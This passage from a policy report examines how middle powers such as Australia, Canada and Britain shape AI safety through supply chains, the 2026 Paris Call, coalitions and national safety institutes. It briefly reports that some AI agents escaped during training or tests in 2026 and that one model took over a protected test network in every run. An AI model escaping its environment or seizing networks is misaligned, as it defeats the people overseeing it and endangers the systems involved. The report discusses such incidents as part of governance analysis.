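Data could also give a middle power some influence. Brookings argues that decades of records from Japanese factories are hard to copy and valuable for training AI to control machines. Companies could let a model learn from the records at each site without moving them. A government might offer access in exchange for safety testing, but manufacturers own most of these records and would want something for themselves.

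### Why nobody uses the chip supply chain

In theory, the strongest source of influence is the supply chain for advanced chips. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply much of what American AI depends on, including the machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers, the wafers themselves and the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. A government could refuse to license exports until American developers accepted its safety rules.

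No middle power appears to have tried this to improve AI safety. Brookings expects that even a mild joint effort by middle powers to become less dependent would provoke the United States, which could restrict sales of advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security ties as pressure. American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment that other countries build with American technology. Japan's main project to develop AI for robots is due to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so a dispute over chips could stop Japan's own work.

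Leicht calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", although he thinks desperate governments might do it anyway. Brookings says countries should not treat their place in the supply chain as a means of pressure, and that mutual dependence is a reason for both sides to show restraint. Restraint is probably the most these countries can get from their leverage. The threat of using it may discourage Washington from cutting them off, but carrying it out over a missed safety test would be too dangerous.

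Working together would spread the risk of retaliation, but it could also bring more pressure from Washington. Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to a Reuters report cited by Brookings, the US State Department drafted a letter telling signatories that they could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a Chinese-led organisation, and it is unclear whether the department sent the letter. But the wording is broad enough to cover a group of middle powers that set their own rules for American companies.

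### The Paris Call

The most ambitious joint effort so far is the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as building on earlier commitments, including those that companies made in Seoul.

First, the signatories agree to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, without sensitive details, and to create a public collection of test methods and findings. This could prevent some of the confusion over scores that the Network's joint exercises uncovered.

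The second part covers responsibility. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to have a way of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages matters because the agents that escaped in 2026 were in training or tests. The shutdown promise does not help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage.

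The third part of the Call covers warnings about serious incidents. Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and will explore whether a new way of cooperating would help. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The Call sets no deadline for reporting, so a company that took 84 days to tell a government about a break-in would not clearly have violated the Call.

The list of signatories changed as more governments joined:

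| Published list | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn |
| Netherlands, 10 November | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same companies, without Sakana AI |

The first list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which also names four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The second comes from Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is not clear why Sakana AI is missing from the later list. Neither list includes Australia, India, Singapore or South Korea.

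The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google's absence from the signatories is notable because it had already promised Britain priority access to its frontier models.

The Call sets no shared limits on risk, contains no penalties, and assigns no one to check whether signatories keep their commitments. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, says it is unclear how anyone will enforce it. CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked enforcement power. The promise to support independent testing applies only "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that refuses testers access today could claim to be complying.

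The strictest sentence commits signatories to follow safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds little in a country without such standards, but it could help a government that later writes them. If a company objected to a new testing law, ministers could point out that it had already accepted the principle in Paris.

### What should middle powers aim for?

Some experts want middle powers to form a coalition and set safety rules. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that speakers at a private meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 suggested a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. One said that worried staff at frontier developers wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". A coalition could offer a market that companies would hesitate to leave, and a company could not easily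 play one member off against another.

One adviser at the meeting said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition, but it is also a reason to doubt that one would hold together. Any member could get a data centre or early access to a model by offering a company easier terms. Leicht makes the same objection to a more extreme plan from the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI, which he says would have middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure.

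Leicht thinks safety advocates in middle powers should mostly stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers. He wants them to serve their own country's interests first, by helping it defend against criminals who use AI, protect workers' incomes and avoid conflicts that AI could make worse. He argues that campaigns for global rules use up scarce staff and money, make advocates look disloyal at home and help American opponents dismiss safety as a European idea. A country that became stronger this way might later gain some influence over AI development.

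Leicht's advice on defence is useful whatever happens to global rules, but defence may not be enough. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected test network in every run, and a hospital or small town cannot count on keeping up with attackers who have such models. For the most serious risks, a country also depends on precautions that only the developer can take. Leicht wrote before the EU began enforcing its rules, and the Commission has since got answers from the companies. His prediction was about rules that become very burdensome, so these answers do not refute it. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a better test.

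McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern would instead put deployment first. In the RUSI essay, they argue that most factories and hospitals don't need the best model, so Britain and Canada should concentrate on using good ones widely and safely. Their plan includes joint testing because people are unlikely to accept AI they don't trust. But widespread use of foreign models makes a country more vulnerable to losing them. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, customers who had built their work around them had no say. Open-weight models would reduce this risk, since nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but users would have to manage security themselves.

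Brookings wants middle powers to build more of their own technology for critical services such as power grids, hospitals and ports, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as what it costs. This would give them alternatives without trying to match the United States in everything. But it would require several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings estimates that the most plausible public funds could provide only tens of billions.

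A cheaper choice is to rely on one ally and manage the dependence. Brookings sees alignment with Washington as the default for Japan and South Korea, which joined Pax Silica early. They get help with chip supplies and some protection from Chinese pressure. Even Carney, who had warned in Davos against having to choose between great powers, reportedly agreed in June that the United States could lead an international coalition on AI. But an ally can change the terms without consulting its partners. The American order that month cut off friendly countries along with everyone else, and a country with no other supplier could do little except wait.

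Some countries could specialise in verification, which means independently checking whether a developer's claims about a model and its safeguards are true. This costs far less than building frontier models and suits countries with good researchers, as Britain has shown. However, testers can check only what a company lets them see, and a bad result changes little unless someone has the power to act on it.

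Britain has testers but lacks the EU's legal powers over AI developers, and the EU has too few testers. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so the two could help each other. Britain would have to weigh this against the risk that companies would share less with its testers if the testers' findings could lead to a fine.

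## What have countries copied from one another, and what did they change?

The eight national bodies do similar work, but most grew out of institutions their countries already had. The best evidence of copying involves British testing methods, software and staff. Australia started last and has been the most open about what it borrowed from others.

| Country | Host | Form | Annual budget | Legal powers | Route to models | Route to researchers |
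|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Science ministry | State laboratory | £66 million | None | Voluntary access, often before release | Own staff, grants, University of Oxford |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | Policy office with two research streams | C$10 million at first | None; a bill would create a separate regulator | Open-weight models, case-by-case talks | Grants through CIFAR |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Research centre working with a regulator | About A$11 million | None | Open-weight models, an agreement with Microsoft | University staff, international meetings |
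| Japan | IPA, a public agency | Small secretariat under many ministries | Unclear | None | Agreements to exchange information | Partner bodies such as NICT |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state laboratory | Testing laboratory with a consortium | Unclear | None; its ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Open-weight models, agreements with developers | ETRI staff, the consortium |
| France | Two government services | Federation of four public bodies | Mostly within members' budgets | None | Unclear | Inria |
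| India | IndiaAI Mission | Hub with partner cells | Unclear | None | Unclear | Competitions, partner cells |
| Australia | Industry department | Branch of the department | A$7.5 million | None; the government has proposed a separate regulator | Agreement with Anthropic, joint tests | CSIRO, Gradient Institute |

Canada's first funding is about a third larger per year than Australia's, but it leaves less for work other than outside research. Australia has A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. Canada has C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, and the two dollars are worth roughly the same. C$27 million of the Canadian money goes to CIFAR for outside research, which leaves C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, for everything else.

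The British figure comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The Singaporean figure comes from Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, and may be too high, because it is close to the S$50 million grant for the whole Digital Trust Centre spread over five years. Australia's funding is small but fairly secure, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources has A$7.9 million a year for the institute from 2029–30, with no end date.

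### How to tell borrowing from coincidence

The governments that set up institutes after Britain's summit could have reached similar answers separately, because they attended the same summits and had the same problem. France and India, for example, both chose a federated form in early 2025, and nothing suggests that either took the idea from the other. The term "Bletchley effect", which people were using by 2024 for the spread of institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), may therefore overstate how much other countries copied Britain.

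Better evidence of copying would be a government saying what it copied from another country, staff moving between institutes, or two institutes using the same software or test methods. A submission asking a government to follow a foreign example also helps, though it shows only that the government had heard of the idea.

### Testers inside government

The in-house testing team passes most of these checks. In the July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton, Australia's assistant technology minister, called the British institute the acknowledged global leader on frontier risks and said its experience "will now flow directly into ours". The Australian team includes former staff of the British institute. Australian researchers also ran hacking tests with the British institute in 2025, before Australia announced its own institute.

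Hiring matters a great deal because few people do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the non-profits and government institutes that specialise in safety evaluation have a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, and the British institute employs many of them. A country that starts late will probably have to recruit from existing teams or spend years training its own staff.

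Australia also seems to have taken its list of dangers from Britain. Charlton's speech mentions the priorities in the British institute's research agenda of May 2025. They match the risks in the Australian institute's first job advertisements, which hey.paris, a commentary site, quoted around the end of that year:

| British research agenda | Australian job advertisements |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Enhanced cyber capabilities |
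| Dual-use science | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse |
| Autonomous systems | Loss-of-control scenarios |
| Human influence | Information integrity and influence |
| Societal resilience | Broader systemic risks |

The two lists match closely, but safety researchers in many countries would write a similar one, so the match is weaker evidence of copying than the movement of staff is.

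In copying Britain's institute, Australia changed how the institute is run more than the work it does. Britain ran its institute like a start-up, whereas the Australian department planned to hire through the usual public service procedures. Charlton said the Australian institute was testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month, so it is unclear how much of the testing its own staff did. Australia also kept "safety" in the name, although Britain had dropped it nine months earlier.

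Japan may adopt the British and American practice of testing with companies, which its institute has pointed to as something to explore, but so far this is only a plan.

### Free software

Software is easier to trace than policy, because users generally know where it came from. Several national institutes run Inspect, the British toolkit, which is open source and includes more than 100 ready-made evaluations, according to hey.paris. In June 2026 AISI released an "Engineering Playbook" and more of the software behind its tests. An institute that uses these tools saves months of programming and adopts British decisions about how to structure a test. In 2025 the nine institutes that tested AI agents together used American software for their harder hacking puzzles.

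Singapore and the UK much more likely saw the same need than copied each other when they built Project Moonshot and Inspect, their free toolkits for testing AI. Both toolkits came out in May 2024, and Singapore had been offering companies its AI Verify framework since 2022. Japan's free tool came later, in September 2025, but its questions follow Japan's own guides and there is no stated debt to either country.

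### Research grants and advice to business

Canada, Britain and India already paid for science through competitions, so none needed a foreign example to fund AI safety research that way. Canada used CIFAR, which had run the national AI strategy with the government since 2017. Britain announced its grants six months before Canada had a safety institute, and India chose its first eight projects in October 2024, before it had an institute of its own.

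The actual transfer came later, when Canada joined the Alignment Project, a fund that Britain had designed. CIFAR chose how to support Canadian teams within it. Australia instead works directly with CSIRO and the Gradient Institute. According to Charlton's speech, which does not mention CIFAR, British partners support the CSIRO project on how people can oversee capable AI systems.

Singapore and Australia both separate testing from advice to business, leaving most dealings with business to a body outside the institute, while Japan gives both jobs to one institute. The similarity between Singapore and Australia also need not be a sign of imitation, because Australia kept an arrangement it already had and added an institute to supply technical advice. Its National AI Centre was meeting businesses between June and October 2022, according to the centre's *Listening tour* (2024), which thanks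 135 organisations. Australia did not have an institute until more than three years later.

### What Australian experts asked for

Australian campaigners had several years to study other countries before their own government acted. In August 2024, Australians for AI Safety (2024) complained that the country had "yet to position itself to learn from" work abroad. The group's release before the 2025 election, *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*, named the institutes of Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada and the EU's AI Act as the benchmark for Australia. The group wanted independent testing and legal duties for companies.

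Others made economic and strategic arguments. Good Ancestors, the charity that coordinates Australians for AI Safety, told the Treasury in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) that an institute would help Australia win a share of the world market for AI assurance. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* warned that other countries could use Australia's dependence on their technical expertise as leverage. The American export order of June 2026 later showed that the worry about dependence was justified, though having its own testers would not have protected Australia from the order.

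Chaney (2025), an independent member of parliament, made the most detailed proposal in *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*. She called the British institute the "gold standard" for funding and praised its willingness to pay high salaries. Chaney wanted an independent institute with no regulatory powers, and would have left promoting AI to the National AI Centre. She thought institutes abroad concentrated on unlikely catastrophes, so she wanted Australia's to monitor harm from AI tools already in use as well.

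In late 2025 Good Ancestors surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about the planned institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports these results:

- 67.9% said strong international connections would attract people like them to a job there.
- 58.2% wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy. Another 30.6% preferred catastrophic risks alone, and 11.2% preferred only the broader harms.
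- 90% said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal breaker.
- More than half said they would not take a job there if it had less than $10 million a year.

Some respondents seem to have skipped questions. No whole number of people out of 139 gives 58.2%, but the percentages for the three answers about the mission exactly match 57, 30 and 11 people out of 98. Good Ancestors had also campaigned for the institute, so its survey probably reached many people who shared its views. The survey is good evidence of what likely recruits wanted, but weaker evidence of what Australian experts in general thought.

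The Australian government followed the advice on the institute's mission. Charlton described both everyday harms and frontier risks as part of Australian policy, and Weatherall reports that the institute's head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on both. This differs from the British institute, which gave up its work on bias. The government also followed Chaney's advice to keep enforcement out of the institute and let the National AI Centre advise businesses.

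Australia did not follow the advice on independence and funding. The institute is a branch of a department, and its A$7.5 million a year is below the level that more than half of the survey's respondents said they would accept. It still hired people from the British institute and Google DeepMind, so low funding may deter recruits less than the survey suggested. Australia also did not give the institute a basis in law, which Hey.paris had recommended after a new American government changed the mission of the US institute.

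On rules for companies, the Australian government first rejected the experts' advice and then moved towards it. Its December 2025 AI plan left out mandatory guardrails that the government had earlier proposed. Rajesh Johnsam of Flinders University was among the academics who criticised the plan in comments collected by the Science Media Centre. Eleven months later, the government proposed a regulator. The proposal resembles Canada's, but the government has not said that it drew on Canada or the EU. McGuirk (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, notes that Australia had earlier appointed an online safety regulator, which is at least as likely a model.

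### Published assessments

Early comparisons described the institutes without assessing how well they worked. Araujo and colleagues grouped them by features such as their mandate and legal powers. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* compared institutes that governments built from scratch with those that grew out of older bodies.

The broadest later assessment is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Its writing group came mainly from Chinese universities and institutes and from the conference itself. It rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, each with five tiers, using public information up to the end of August 2026. The two highest tiers mean that a country has "relatively stable" arrangements. About two-thirds of the countries reached them for setting and updating standards, fewer than 40% for red-teaming and similar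 tests, and only about a quarter for reporting incidents.

The results suggest that writing standards is easier than building a team of testers, which fits what happened in Japan. But the assessment warns against reading it as a ranking. It covers whole countries, so it cannot show how much an institute contributed. It also relies on public documents, so a country might do well by publishing a good plan it never carries out, or do badly because its testers work in secret.

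*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the British institute "adequate" on sharing capacity across countries, partly because anyone can use Inspect. It rates the institute's resilience "strained" because the institute has no basis in law and politicians changed its scope. It rates corrigibility, or how well problems can be corrected, "failing". Different criteria could easily change which country looks best. South Korea's institute would probably do better than Britain's on legal basis, but it has published far less about the models it tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* singles out Britain for how much it reveals about its methods and findings, but calls the amount "still limited".

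### Why nobody can say which model works best

Most of the institutes were set up in 2024 or later, and the Australian one began work only in 2026. A research grant can take years to produce anything useful. The institutes' most valuable work may also be the least visible. For example, if British testers find a dangerous flaw in a model before its release and the company fixes it, neither side may want to publish the details.

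Even full records would not show what would have happened without the institute. The company might have found the same flaw a week later, or criminals might have found it first. A researcher could compare models that went through outside testing with models that did not, but companies decide which models to submit. Testing would look more effective than it was if they submitted only their safest models, and less effective if they submitted the most worrying ones.

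The same problem affects claims about money. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* says Britain's institute has 16 times Australia's funding and gets early access to models "as a result". The ratio is about right, since Britain's £66 million is roughly A$125 million, or 17 times Australia's A$7.5 million. The explanation is less convincing, because Britain also started first, hosted the summit where companies promised access, and could offer help from its intelligence agencies. Even with 16 times the funding, Australia might still wait longer than Britain for new models.

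The influence of advice is also easy to overestimate. When the government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering welcomed the adoption of its recommendation (ATSE, 2025). The academy had published its report the week before. But officials told ministers on 24 November that their planning was already "well-progressed", and Australia had signed the Seoul declaration on AI safety eighteen months earlier. The academy may have strengthened the case, but its report probably did not cause the decision.

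The Australian department's plans for the institute included performance indicators and a way to evaluate its work. Hey.paris proposes testing whether the institute can answer questions that no other Australian body can, such as how the AI systems in government services fail, or how well they handle Indigenous names and regional accents. This would be more demanding than counting meetings or publications, which would be easy but would reveal little. An outsider could check the institute's answers without seeing a company's secrets.
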